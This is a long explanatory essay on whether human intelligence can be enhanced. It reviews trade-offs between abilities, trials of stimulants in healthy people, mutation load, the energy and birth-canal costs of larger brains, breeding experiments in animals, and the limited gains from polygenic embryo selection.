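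Let F(t) be the total payoff from spending *t* seconds on a goal, and let *T* be the time it takes to switch to another goal of the same kind. Each goal then takes *t* + *T* seconds, so the average payoff per second is F(t)/(t + T). It is worth staying as long as the current goal is still paying more than this average. The best time to leave is when the two are equal:

F′(t) = F(t)/(t + T)

Here F′(t) is the rate of gain from the current goal. In Hills and Hertwig's example, F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and switching takes five seconds, so the best time to spend on each goal is about 2.9 seconds.

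| Seconds on each goal | Share of that goal's payoff collected | Payoff per second, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 72% |
| 2.9 | 83% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 91% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 64% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 38% |

Someone who stays for ten seconds gets almost everything from each goal, but their payoff per second is about a third below the best.

Now suppose a concentration drug makes everyone persist three times as long. It would help some people and harm others. Someone who usually gives up after one second would stay for three, and their payoff per second would rise by 39 per cent. Someone who usually stays for three seconds would stay for nine, and their payoff per second would fall by 32 per cent.

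The best time also depends on the task. If switching took 20 seconds instead of five, the best time would be about 4.6 seconds. So a drug that harms someone in one job could help the same person in another.

### When one ability takes from another

A change that makes people better at one task can also make them worse at others. Hills and Hertwig argue that when two abilities are near their best balance, the loss is larger than the gain.

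Suppose that two abilities share 100 units of some resource, such as brain tissue, and that performance at each is the square root of the units it gets. Total performance is highest when each ability has 50 units and scores 7.07. If a drug moves 20 units from the second ability to the first, the first gains 1.30 and the second loses 1.59. If it moves 40 units, the gain is 2.42 and the loss is 3.91. The loss exceeds the gain because each added unit helps less than the one before, while each unit taken away hurts more.

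But if the first ability starts with only 30 units, moving 20 to it produces a gain of 1.59 and a loss of 1.30. Hills and Hertwig therefore expect enhancement to work best for people whose ability in some area is well below the best level.

A small shift away from the best balance does little harm. Moving two units from one ability to the other produces a gain of 0.140 and a loss of 0.143. The best balance also depends on how much each ability matters, so someone who values the first ability twice as much as the second does best by giving it 80 units. Selection may have set the balance well for leaving descendants, but a different balance may be better for a surgeon or a composer.

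### What stimulants do to healthy people

Both parts of this theory predict that drugs will help some people more than others. The average effects on healthy people are modest. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a meta-analysis that combined the results of many trials of methylphenidate (Ritalin) and found some benefit for memory, but no significant improvement in attention or in planning and self-control. According to *The impact of neuroscience on society*, methylphenidate and amphetamine improve learning mainly on tests given after a delay, so the drugs may help the brain store memories. They may also work partly by increasing motivation. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* cites research in which methylphenidate made students more interested in mathematical exercises.

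Hills and Hertwig report larger differences between individuals. In one study, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance in people with lower IQs but not in those with higher IQs. In another, people took amphetamine and looked for a word that linked three others. Those who had done badly without the drug improved, and those who had done well got worse.

Results like the second should be interpreted with care, because anyone who does unusually well one day will probably do less well on another. If researchers group people by their scores on the placebo day, the drug will seem to make the best scorers worse and the worst scorers better, even if it does nothing.

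*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested three stimulants on much harder problems. Volunteers had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items it could carry. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, and the items are a radio that weighs 6 kilograms and is worth £12, and two lamps that each weigh 5 kilograms and are worth £9. The radio is worth the most per kilogram, but it leaves no room for a lamp, and the two lamps together are worth £18. With 10 or 12 items, people need a systematic approach to find the best set.

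Forty people aged 18 to 35 took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo on four separate days, in an order that neither they nor the researchers knew. Each day they attempted eight of these problems twice. They found the best set about half the time, and the drugs made no significant difference. But they worked much harder with the drugs. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine, and moved six or seven more items in or out of the knapsack. The increases with modafinil were too small to be statistically significant. The knapsacks they chose with the drugs were worth slightly less on average.

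Each move added less value on all three drugs than on the placebo. People's first full knapsack also had fewer items in common with the best one, which suggests they were choosing more randomly. Those who gained more than average from each move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on each drug, and vice versa.

If the best performers on the placebo day were partly lucky, their scores on the drugs would fall back towards the average but wouldn't normally drop below it, so luck doesn't easily explain this reversal. One reason to doubt the reversal is that people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, even though the two drugs affect the brain in similar ways. It would be worth repeating the experiment with more people before relying on this result. The doses were at the high end of what doctors prescribe, so smaller ones might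 do less harm. The finding that people worked harder without doing better is more secure.

### Better memory and its side effects

The best-known animal example involves the NMDA receptor, which helps the brain learn by helping to strengthen the connection between two nerve cells when they are active together. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues bred mice that made extra NR2B, a part of the receptor that is more common in young animals and keeps the receptor open for longer. The mice recognised objects after longer delays than ordinary mice, and learned faster to find a hidden platform in a pool.

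In 2001 another group of researchers reported that these mice responded normally to brief pain but more strongly to the lasting pain of an inflamed injury. Bostrom and colleagues cite this stronger response as an example of a hidden drawback that would have reduced fitness in the wild. The same receptor is involved in both learning and persistent pain, because both depend on strengthening the connections between nerve cells. But the mice lived in cages, so the experiments can't show whether the benefit would have outweighed the drawback in nature. People could also treat the pain separately, which natural selection couldn't do for wild mice.

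Hills and Hertwig's human example is Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian whose memory seemed limitless to Alexander Luria, the psychologist who studied him. Shereshevskii could repeat long lists years after hearing them once. But he found faces hard to remember because he noticed every change of expression, so the same face kept looking different. When Luria gave him a table of numbers in a simple repeating order, he memorised it without noticing the pattern. Hills and Hertwig suggest that remembering everything makes it harder to pick out what matters.

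This is plausible, but Shereshevskii was one very unusual man. He had strong synaesthesia, so sounds produced colours and tastes for him, which may have caused some of his difficulties. Modern memory champions compete at matching names to faces, though they rely on training rather than unusual brains.

Experiments offer better evidence of such trade-offs. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes one in which Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh taught people new number symbols while passing a weak current through their brains. Stimulating one area helped people learn the symbols but made them worse at using them automatically. Stimulating another area had the opposite effects.

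Even a clear strength can be a weakness in the wrong setting. Hills and Hertwig mention that people with a good working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds, often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore. This helps when they are studying in a café, but not when a friend is shouting a warning.

Their most dramatic example is the claim that selection for intelligence explains why some inherited diseases are more common among Ashkenazi Jews. This example is much less reliable, because the hypothesis is disputed and many geneticists think the diseases became common by chance in a small founding population. Bostrom and Sandberg treated it as an untested prediction in 2008 and left it out of their 2021 version.

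### Harmful variants that selection never finishes removing

Some people are far more intelligent than others without any obvious drawback. People who score higher on intelligence tests are also healthier and live longer on average. The Algernon argument could still be true despite this apparent evidence against it. Two abilities can compete for resources within each brain, while some people have more of both because they are healthier or had a better start in life. Similarly, rich families tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, although money spent on a house can't also be spent on a car.

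Another explanation is mutation load, the burden of slightly harmful gene variants that each person carries. Selection removes these variants, but new mutations keep replacing them. Suppose a gene acquires a harmful mutation once in every 100,000 times that parents pass it on, and each damaged copy reduces its carrier's expected number of children by 0.1 per cent. Damaged copies will become more common until selection removes them as fast as mutation adds them, which happens when they make up 0.00001/0.001, or 1 per cent, of all copies.

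Suppose there are 1,000 such genes. Everyone has two copies of each, so people carry 20 damaged copies on average. Most people will have between 11 and 29, by chance. If each damaged copy lowers intelligence by the same small amount, people will differ a great deal even though their brains have the same design.

If mutation load is important, it is a good explanation for why we haven't already evolved to be smarter. Selection has favored higher intelligence all along, but new mutations keep lowering it. Repairing the damaged genes, or choosing embryos with fewer of them, might then raise intelligence without making anything else worse. It might even improve health, since genes that matter to the brain often matter elsewhere in the body.

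But this kind of improvement has a ceiling, because someone with no damaged copies would have nothing left to repair. In the example, that person would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the average. Such a mind would be remarkable, and only about one person in 500 million would be born with no damaged copies by chance.

In 2016 Andrea Ganna and colleagues found that people with more rare, damaging variants in important genes had slightly less education on average, especially when the genes were active in the brain. But common variants explained more of the differences, and upbringing and schooling matter too. Researchers also can't assume that every variant linked to lower test scores is only harmful. APOE ε4 has benefits in childhood, and other variants may have benefits that nobody has measured, which would be lost if those variants were removed.

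### Repairing a design and improving it

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that people confuse a better design with a better example of the same design when they use the similarity of human brains to predict that AI will pass quickly from the level of the least intelligent person to that of the most intelligent. They reason that because the differences between these brains are small, getting from one level to the other should take little work.

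She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some can travel at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon, because the car already contains nearly all the design work that a fast one needs. An inventor's own car, still slower than any of them, lacks that design work. Getting it to rocket speed could take two centuries, even if the inventor expects that to happen soon after it reaches two miles an hour.

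If mutation load causes most of the variation in human intelligence, the range depends on how often harmful mutations arise, how much damage they do and how quickly selection removes them. We would therefore see a similar range whether improving the brain's design was easy or almost impossible. Grace allows one exception, where the harm from a typical mutation is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human. She claims only that mutations might cause most of the variation, and that this possibility weakens any conclusion drawn from the range.

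The same reasoning applies to the limit on what repairs can achieve. If every car in the yard has a few faults, a car with none would be faster than any of them, and a mechanic could build it without inventing anything. Going faster still would require a better engine, and we can't learn how hard that would be to design from the differences between the damaged cars. The differences between people are just as uninformative about how hard it would be to design a brain better than a fully repaired human one. For that we need evidence from cases where the design itself changed, such as the growth of the human brain since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

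## What a larger brain costs the body

Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size, which placed heavy demands on the body. A large brain needs a lot of energy, takes years to grow and has to fit through the mother's pelvis at birth. An even larger brain would bring the same kinds of demands, though modern people can meet some of them much more easily than their ancestors could.

### The energy budget

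An adult human's brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but accounts for 20 to 25 per cent of the energy the body uses at rest. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives the brain's share of energy use as 3 to 4 per cent in most mammals and about 8 per cent in monkeys and apes.

A kilogram of brain uses about 240 kilocalories a day, compared with 13 for a kilogram of resting muscle and 4.5 for fat. A 1.35-kilogram brain therefore uses about 324 kilocalories a day, roughly as much as 25 kilograms of resting muscle. If an animal's body doubles in mass, its energy use typically rises by only about 68 per cent. But *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that a brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of nerve cells, so a primate brain of twice the size would use twice as much energy.

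Children's brains use an even larger share of the body's energy. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. At birth, the brain's glucose use was equivalent to 53 per cent of the body's resting energy use in boys and 60 per cent in girls. It peaked at about 66 per cent around the age of five, when the brain has many more connections between nerve cells than it will keep. Children gain weight most slowly at about the same age, then faster as the brain's demand falls, until puberty. Kuzawa and colleagues concluded that human bodies grow slowly in childhood to free energy for the brain.

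Many things change as children get older, so the timing alone is weak evidence that one change causes the other. *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same link in 42 children aged up to 12. Blood flow to the brain, which closely follows its energy use, peaked at 5.6 years. Body mass index, or weight divided by height squared, was lowest at 4.9 years. But children with more blood flow to the brain than others their age weren't thinner. The study was too small to rule out a modest link, and body mass index counts muscle as well as fat.

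The explanation works, at least in theory. *A model for brain life history evolution* calculates how an organism should divide its energy between growing a brain and growing a body. The best plan includes slow body growth in childhood, while the brain is growing and needs more and more energy for upkeep, followed by a growth spurt when all the spare energy can go to the body. According to *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025), the figures for brain tissue's energy needs in this kind of model come from measurements. The model also has to assume how each tissue's energy use relates to what the tissue does, which is harder to measure.

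### Did a smaller gut pay for it?

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler pointed out that humans seemed to use about as much energy at rest as other mammals of our size, despite our much larger brains. They reasoned that some other organ that uses a lot of energy must have shrunk. The human gut is about 60 per cent as large as expected for a primate of our size, and they estimated that this saves about as much energy as the extra brain tissue uses. A small gut can't extract enough energy from leaves, so our ancestors would have needed richer food, such as meat. This idea is called the expensive-tissue hypothesis.

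Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested whether larger brains come with smaller guts in 100 species of mammals, including 23 primates. They excluded fat when they compared animals' sizes, because a fat animal's organs look small for its weight. Species with larger brains had less fat, but they didn't have smaller guts, and there was little sign that any other organ that uses a lot of energy was smaller.

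Losing fat can't have directly freed the energy for a larger brain, because fat uses so little energy that an animal would have to lose 53 kilograms of it to run one more kilogram of brain. A likelier explanation is that fat and brains are alternative ways to survive a food shortage, since a fat animal can live off its reserves while a clever one may find something else to eat. Humans are an exception, with both large brains and at least three times as much body fat as chimpanzees.

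The original hypothesis has more support in fish. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* reports that cichlid species with larger brains have shorter guts. Other researchers have found the same pattern in frogs and toads but not in birds or bats.

*Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition* (Bezerra, Helle and colleagues, 2024) reports the first test of the hypothesis within a group of living humans, 70 young women of South Asian ancestry who were scanned in London. The gut moves too much to measure well in a scanner, so the researchers measured muscle and other organs. Their main analysis suggested that greater investment in the brain reduces investment in these tissues, with an estimated effect of −0.41, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −1.13 to 0.23, so the data are also compatible with no effect. A more conventional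 analysis of the same women gave a slightly positive estimate. The volunteers were mostly well-fed students, which may have made any competition between their organs harder to detect.

Our ancestors could also have saved energy without shrinking an organ. National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains?* mentions slower growth and walking on two legs, which takes less energy than climbing or walking on the knuckles.

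### How many hours a day can an animal eat?

An animal could eat more instead of saving energy, but it may run out of time. In 2012 Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated this limit from the feeding habits of wild primates. The energy a primate gets from each hour of feeding rises in proportion to body mass to the power 0.526, but the energy it needs rises faster, roughly in proportion to body mass to the power 0.75. Feeding time therefore rises with body mass to the power 0.224, so a primate ten times as heavy needs to eat for about 1.7 times as long.

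Great apes spend up to about eight hours a day feeding. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel's model implies that an animal on a similar raw diet can get enough energy for a very large body or a very large brain, but not both. By their estimate, humans on that diet would have to feed for more than nine hours a day. The researchers concluded that our ancestors probably escaped this limit by cooking, which makes food softer and easier to digest.

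The result depends heavily on the exponent of 0.526, which came from only ten species that eat mostly plants. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) objects that the model leaves out other changes in diet, such as eating more meat and fat. It redoes the calculation assuming that the energy an animal gets from an hour of foraging doesn't depend on its body mass. An early human who found a carcass could have obtained much more energy in an hour than a gorilla gets from leaves, even without fire.

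Both sides agree that a large brain needs a rich diet. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) finds that primates with larger brains for their bodies tend to eat more fruit, with a correlation of 0.415. Diet therefore accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation in relative brain size, leaving most of it unexplained.

### Raising the whole budget

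Later measurements suggest that humans use unusually large amounts of energy, contrary to Aiello and Wheeler's assumption. Pontzer, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*, gave humans and apes water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The rates at which these leave the body show how much carbon dioxide it produces, and therefore how much energy it uses. After adjusting for body size and activity, humans used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans.

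The extra two-thirds of our brain uses about 216 kilocalories a day. Humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees, which is enough to fuel the extra brain tissue and leave nearly 200 for other purposes, such as having children more often. Much of the increase is in the energy the body uses at rest, which removes a good part of the puzzle that the smaller gut was supposed to solve. Our resting energy use may have looked ordinary for our weight because humans carry a lot of fat, which uses hardly any energy.

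Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues (2024), in *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism*, went further and argued that humans escaped a trade-off that constrains other primates. They compared each group with a typical mammal of the same size living at the same temperature, and adjusted for body fat. In this table, 1 means that a group uses as much energy as that typical mammal:

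| | Total energy | Energy at rest | Energy for activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 0.96 | 1.33 | 0.62 |
| Chimpanzees | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.49 |
| Hadza hunter-gatherers, Tanzania | 1.42 | 1.64 | 1.24 |
| Americans | 1.20 | similar to the Hadza | 0.87 |

Chimpanzees use almost 50 per cent more energy at rest than a typical mammal, but make up for it by moving about half as much. The Hadza use more energy both at rest and on movement. Yegian and colleagues think heat limits how much energy the other primates can use. All the energy a body uses eventually turns into heat, and the body has to lose that heat as fast as it produces it. Humans can lose more because they sweat well.

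The chimpanzees lived in zoos and sanctuaries, where they may have been unusually inactive. But if wild chimpanzees were 50 per cent more active, their figure for activity would still be only 0.74. A bigger weakness is that the Hadza's resting energy use was estimated with an equation, not measured. Other researchers also doubt that humans have escaped the trade-off. *The aorta in humans and African great apes* (2023) finds that humans have a wider aorta for their body mass than chimpanzees and gorillas do, which fits a larger energy budget. But it supports the view that active people offset the energy they use in exercise by using less elsewhere in the body.

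Gut microbes may have helped too. *The primate gut microbiota contributes to interspecific differences in host metabolism* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers put microbes from three primate species into mice that had none of their own. Microbes from the two species with relatively larger brains led the mice to use more energy, while those from the third led them to store more fat. With only three species, it is hard to know whether brain size explains the difference.

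Of these explanations, the larger energy budget has the best evidence, because researchers have measured it directly. It doesn't rule out the others. A larger budget requires more food per day, which our ancestors could have obtained by cooking, hunting or sharing, and a richer diet would have allowed the gut to shrink.

### The birth canal

The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn proposed in 1960 that a narrow pelvis is better for walking upright, but giving birth to large-headed babies requires a wide one. He called this conflict the obstetrical dilemma, and thought human babies are helpless because they have to be born before their heads get too big.

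Holly Dunsworth and colleagues challenged this account in 2012. They calculated that a birth canal only about three centimetres wider would allow babies to be born with brains as developed as a newborn chimpanzee's, and many women already have a pelvis that wide. They suggested that the mother's energy supply sets the limit instead. By the end of pregnancy she uses energy at about twice her normal resting rate, close to the most people can sustain for months, and the fetus needs more every week. In 2015 Anna Warrener and colleagues measured energy use and found that people with wider hips walked and ran no less efficiently.

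Newer evidence has partly revived the dilemma. In 2025 Liaoyi Xu and colleagues studied body scans and genetic data from about 31,000 people in Britain. Wider birth canals were associated with slower walking and a higher risk of hip arthritis. Narrower ones were associated with more obstructed labour but fewer disorders of the pelvic floor, the muscles that support the organs above them. So a wide pelvis does seem to have disadvantages, even if it doesn't make walking less efficient. The study also found that genes for a wider head tend to occur with genes for a wider birth canal, which would make difficult births less common.

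The dilemma may not be uniquely human either. Nicole Webb and colleagues reported in 2024 that chimpanzee babies also fit tightly through the birth canal, which would mean the problem got gradually worse over a long period.

The birth canal limits intelligence less than it first appears to, because it constrains only the size of the head at birth. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so adult brains could become considerably larger through more growth after birth alone.

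### Breeding animals for bigger brains

Comparisons between species can't easily separate the effects of a larger brain from those of other differences. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues tried to isolate these effects by breeding guppies for brain size. They started three populations of 75 pairs each. Since they could weigh a fish's brain only after killing it, they let each pair breed first, then kept the offspring of parents with especially large or small brains for their body length. After two generations, the large-brained fish had brains about 9 per cent bigger than those of the small-brained fish.

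The researchers then trained the fish to find food by telling two symbols from four. Large-brained females learned this better than small-brained ones, but there was no such difference among males. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, by about 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and had 19 per cent fewer offspring in their first brood. Aiello and Wheeler had predicted this kind of trade-off.

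Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed whether the earlier test showed that larger brains improve learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). In later tests, a larger brain seems to have helped guppies with some tasks and not others. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014), large-brained males were faster to learn a route through a maze to a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports no such advantage in a test where the rewarded choice kept changing, although selection had by then widened the difference to about 15 per cent in brain size and 12 per cent in the number of nerve cells.

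The costs vary as well. Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015) found in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* that large-brained guppies didn't make up for their smaller guts by eating more or digesting better, and young females grew more slowly. Yet according to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, selection for larger brains also increased the traits males use to attract females. If every trait competed with the brain for the same energy, these traits should have shrunk.

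*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* points out that the guppies' relative brain size changed so quickly that the change must have come from gene variants wild guppies already had. We would expect this from the Algernon argument if the variants harmed wild fish about as much as they helped them.

### Breeding animals that learn better

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies for learning ability. They gave flies a choice of orange and pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. A few hours later they offered both jellies without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the jelly that hadn't been bitter, so flies that remembered which jelly to avoid had more descendants. Within about 20 generations, the selected flies learned clearly better than unselected ones.

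In 2003 Mery and Kawecki tested whether breeding flies for learning had harmed them in other ways. They raised larvae from both groups on limited food, together with larvae of a rival strain. Larvae from the selected populations competed less successfully, even though the test gave them no chance to use the learning ability their parents had been selected for. The ability seemed to put them at a disadvantage whether or not they used it. Kawecki's group later reported that flies bred for learning also died about 15 per cent younger.

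The drawbacks were smaller for wasps. *What are the costs of learning?* describes lines of a parasitic wasp that learned faster after ten generations of selection. Their brains were no larger than those of other wasps, and measurements of lifespan, fat reserves, body size and number of eggs showed only modest trade-offs.

Learning can improve without a bigger brain, and the burden on the body depends on the species and on what changes. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to improve the human mind, but a wasp has only very simple things to learn, and none of these experiments tested a broad range of abilities.

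### Rowing and remembering at the same time

Brain and muscle may also compete from minute to minute. Longman, Stock and Wells (2017), in *A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance*, asked 62 male rowers at Cambridge to row as hard as they could for three minutes. On another day, the men studied a list of 75 words for three minutes, then wrote down all they could remember. On a third day, they studied a list while rowing.

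| | Done alone | Done together | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowing power | 390 watts | 340 watts | 12.6% |
| Words recalled | 29.1 | 26.3 | 9.7% |

Rowing performance fell slightly more than memory performance (p = 0.043). Longman and colleagues took this as support for the "selfish brain" hypothesis, which holds that the brain gets fuel first when the brain and muscles both need it.

This conclusion depends on how we measure rowing. On a rowing machine, power rises with the cube of speed, so a 12.6 per cent fall in power is a fall of only about 4.4 per cent in speed. By that measure, memory fell more than rowing. But if we compare each fall with how much the rowers normally differ from each other, rowing fell more. There is no obviously correct way to compare a loss of rowing power with a loss of memory.

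The experiment also doesn't show that the men were short of fuel. It is hard to read a list while moving back and forth, and hard to row flat out while memorising something. An easy check would be to have people study the list while doing something that takes as much attention as rowing but little physical effort.

### Why abler people can still be healthier

If the brain takes resources from the rest of the body, the link between higher intelligence and longer life is puzzling. Lawrence Whalley and Ian Deary traced people from Aberdeen who had taken an intelligence test in 1932, at age 11. Someone who had scored 15 points lower than another was 79 per cent as likely to be alive at 76.

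The rowers show a similar pattern. On average, the men did worse at both tasks when they did them together, but those who remembered more words while rowing also tended to row harder (r = 0.36).

In 1986 Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained how this can happen. They distinguished how much an individual has to spend from how it divides what it has. Suppose that three people each have 100 units of resources and put 20, 25 and 30 per cent into their brains. The person who spends most on the brain has the least left for the body:

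| Total | Share to brain | Brain | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| 100 | 25% | 25 | 75 |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |

Now suppose that their totals differ and their shares are more alike:

| Total | Share to brain | Brain | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24% | 19.2 | 60.8 |
| 100 | 25% | 25 | 75 |
| 120 | 26% | 31.2 | 88.8 |

The third person has the best brain and the best body, despite putting the largest share into the brain. The trade-off still exists, because that person could have an even better body by putting a smaller share into the brain.

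We can work out in general when the two traits rise together. Let *a* be the average total and *b* the average share that goes to the brain, with variances V_A and V_B. If people's totals and shares are unrelated, the covariance of brain and body is

V_A × *b*(1 − *b*) − V_B × (*a*² + V_A)

The first term comes mostly from differences in totals and the second from differences in how people divide them. The traits rise together when the first is larger. Suppose that the average total is 100, the average share is 25 per cent, and shares have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points:

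| Standard deviation of totals | Correlation between brain and body |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.63 |
| 10 | −0.13 |
| 20 | +0.43 |
| 30 | +0.67 |

The trade-off is equally strict in every row, since each unit that goes to the brain is one the body can't have.

Abler people live longer, possibly because factors such as childhood nutrition or mutation load give them larger totals, but they may also get safer jobs, smoke less or follow medical advice more carefully. As the model shows, we can't infer from the correlation whether a trade-off exists. To find one, researchers have to hold the total roughly constant, for instance by comparing each rower with himself. Kotrschal and colleagues did something similar when they selected guppies for brain size relative to body length. If they had kept the fish with the heaviest brains, they might have got bigger, healthier fish and seen no trade-off.

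### Which costs still matter

Where food is plentiful, the extra energy a larger brain needs hardly matters to adults. A brain 20 per cent larger would need about 65 more kilocalories a day, less than a slice of bread provides. For a five-year-old, the increase might be 120 kilocalories. Our ancestors could have starved for lack of that much energy, and some people still could.

Surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal, so a tight fit no longer has to be fatal where hospitals are good. But surgery doesn't increase the mother's energy supply during pregnancy. If that supply limits growth in the womb, a larger brain would have to do more of its growing after birth. Weaker muscles matter less now that machines do most heavy work, although people still need enough muscle to stay healthy in old age.

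A larger brain also produces more heat, and eating more would only add to it. The brain gives off about 16 watts, so one 20 per cent larger would add about three, which the body could easily lose. A brain three times as large would be harder to cool. It would produce 47 watts, but its surface would only about double, so it would depend even more on the blood to carry heat away. *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes* (2022) considers whether heat already influenced brain size in our ancestors.

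Eating more wouldn't solve the wiring problem either. If a brain had twice as many nerve cells and each stayed connected to the same fraction of the others, it would need four times as many connections. If each cell kept the same number of connections, signals would have to pass through more cells. They would also have further to travel, and the thicker fibres that carry signals faster take up more space. A large brain isn't necessarily well connected. Elephants and whales have bigger brains than we do, but *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (2026) notes that they have fewer nerve cells in the cortex, the part most involved in reasoning. Humans have about 16 billion there.

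Size alone may bring only a small benefit. In 2019 Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.19 between brain volume and test performance among more than 13,000 British adults. A brain 20 per cent larger than average is about two standard deviations above it, so we would expect its owner to score about six IQ points higher. Enlarging a brain would produce that gain only if the extra volume causes the higher score. Most differences in intelligence between people must come from something else, and improving that might not require a larger brain.

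Modern life has eased the other burdens of a large brain more than it has shortened childhood. Well-fed children reach puberty a few years earlier than children did in the nineteenth century, but they still grow slowly while their brains develop, and they need many years to learn what adults know. A larger brain might take even longer. Even without the other burdens, people who wanted to raise a more capable generation would have to wait about 20 years to find out how well they had done.

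## How far one generation can raise the next

Parents who want more capable children can choose which of their genes to pass on, without having to design a better brain. Farmers do much the same when they choose which animals to breed, and animal breeders worked out long ago how to predict the gain from one generation to the next.

### The breeder's equation

The standard formula is

R = h²S

where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average and R is how far their children exceed it. The heritability, h², is the share of the differences between individuals that comes from genes whose effects simply add up.

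Suppose the average IQ is 100, the chosen parents average 115 and heritability is 0.5. Their children will average 107.5. The parents pass on only half of their advantage, because the rest came from things like good schooling, luck, or combinations of genes that break up when eggs and sperm form. If these children had children with each other, without further selection, the grandchildren would also average about 107.5, rather than falling further toward 100.

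Breeders get larger gains by selecting fewer parents. The top tenth of a population averages about 26 IQ points above the mean, so their children would average about 113. But raising the human average this way would mean preventing the other nine-tenths from having children. The gain might also be smaller, because able parents tend to give their children more books and better schools, which makes heritability look higher than it is.

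### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection doesn't stop anyone from having children. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often has several embryos, and the clinic can implant the one with the highest polygenic score, a prediction of a trait from many gene variants that each get a small weight. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

(expected best of *n*) × (spread between siblings) × (accuracy of the score)

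The highest of ten values drawn at random from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The figure is 1.16 for five values, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

Siblings differ less than strangers do. Half of the genetic variance in a population is found among siblings within families, so the standard deviation of siblings' scores is 1/√2, or 71 per cent, of the population's. On the IQ scale, the standard deviation is 15 points for the population and 10.6 for siblings.

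Accuracy is the correlation between the score and the trait. It equals the square root of the share of differences in the trait that the score explains. A score that explains 4 per cent of the differences has an accuracy of 0.2. To double the accuracy to 0.4, it would have to explain 16 per cent.

| Share of IQ differences explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
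| 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10 | 13 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 19 | 24 |

Choosing one embryo from ten is a selection of 3.3 bits in every row, but a poor score wastes most of it.

The bottom row matches the projections in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed a score that captured all the additive genetic differences and projected 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos. They thought embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years, with larger effects possible over several generations.

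Real scores were much less accurate. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested one on 919 young Greek men and found that it explained 4.3 per cent of the differences in their cognitive ability. They then paired the men's genomes at random to create 500 simulated couples, each with ten simulated embryos. The top embryo's predicted advantage was typically about 3 points, and ranged from 1 to 7. With five embryos, which is more usual, it was about 2.5.

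Karavani and colleagues also calculated that a thousand embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain from ten. They used an approximation. The exact figure is about 2.1, which is still very little for a hundred times as many embryos.

An individual couple can't rely on getting the average gain. Karavani and colleagues looked at 28 large families with adult children, using a score that explained about 24 per cent of the differences in height. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five. For IQ, they considered a future score that explains 15 per cent of the differences, and assumed that the parents' own scores reveal the rest of the genetic contribution. The highest-scoring of ten embryos from average parents would then have an expected IQ of 106, but still a one in four chance of an IQ below 100.

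Clinics also lose embryos. The best one may not survive freezing, and the second best may not implant. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern modelled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients. A gain of about 3 IQ points from ten embryos shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7 points for a realistic course of treatment.

### Scores that work between siblings

Researchers usually build polygenic scores by comparing people from different families. A genetic variant may look helpful only because it is more common in families that live near good schools. A score that includes such variants can predict which of two strangers will do better, but it is less useful for choosing between two embryos that would grow up in the same home.

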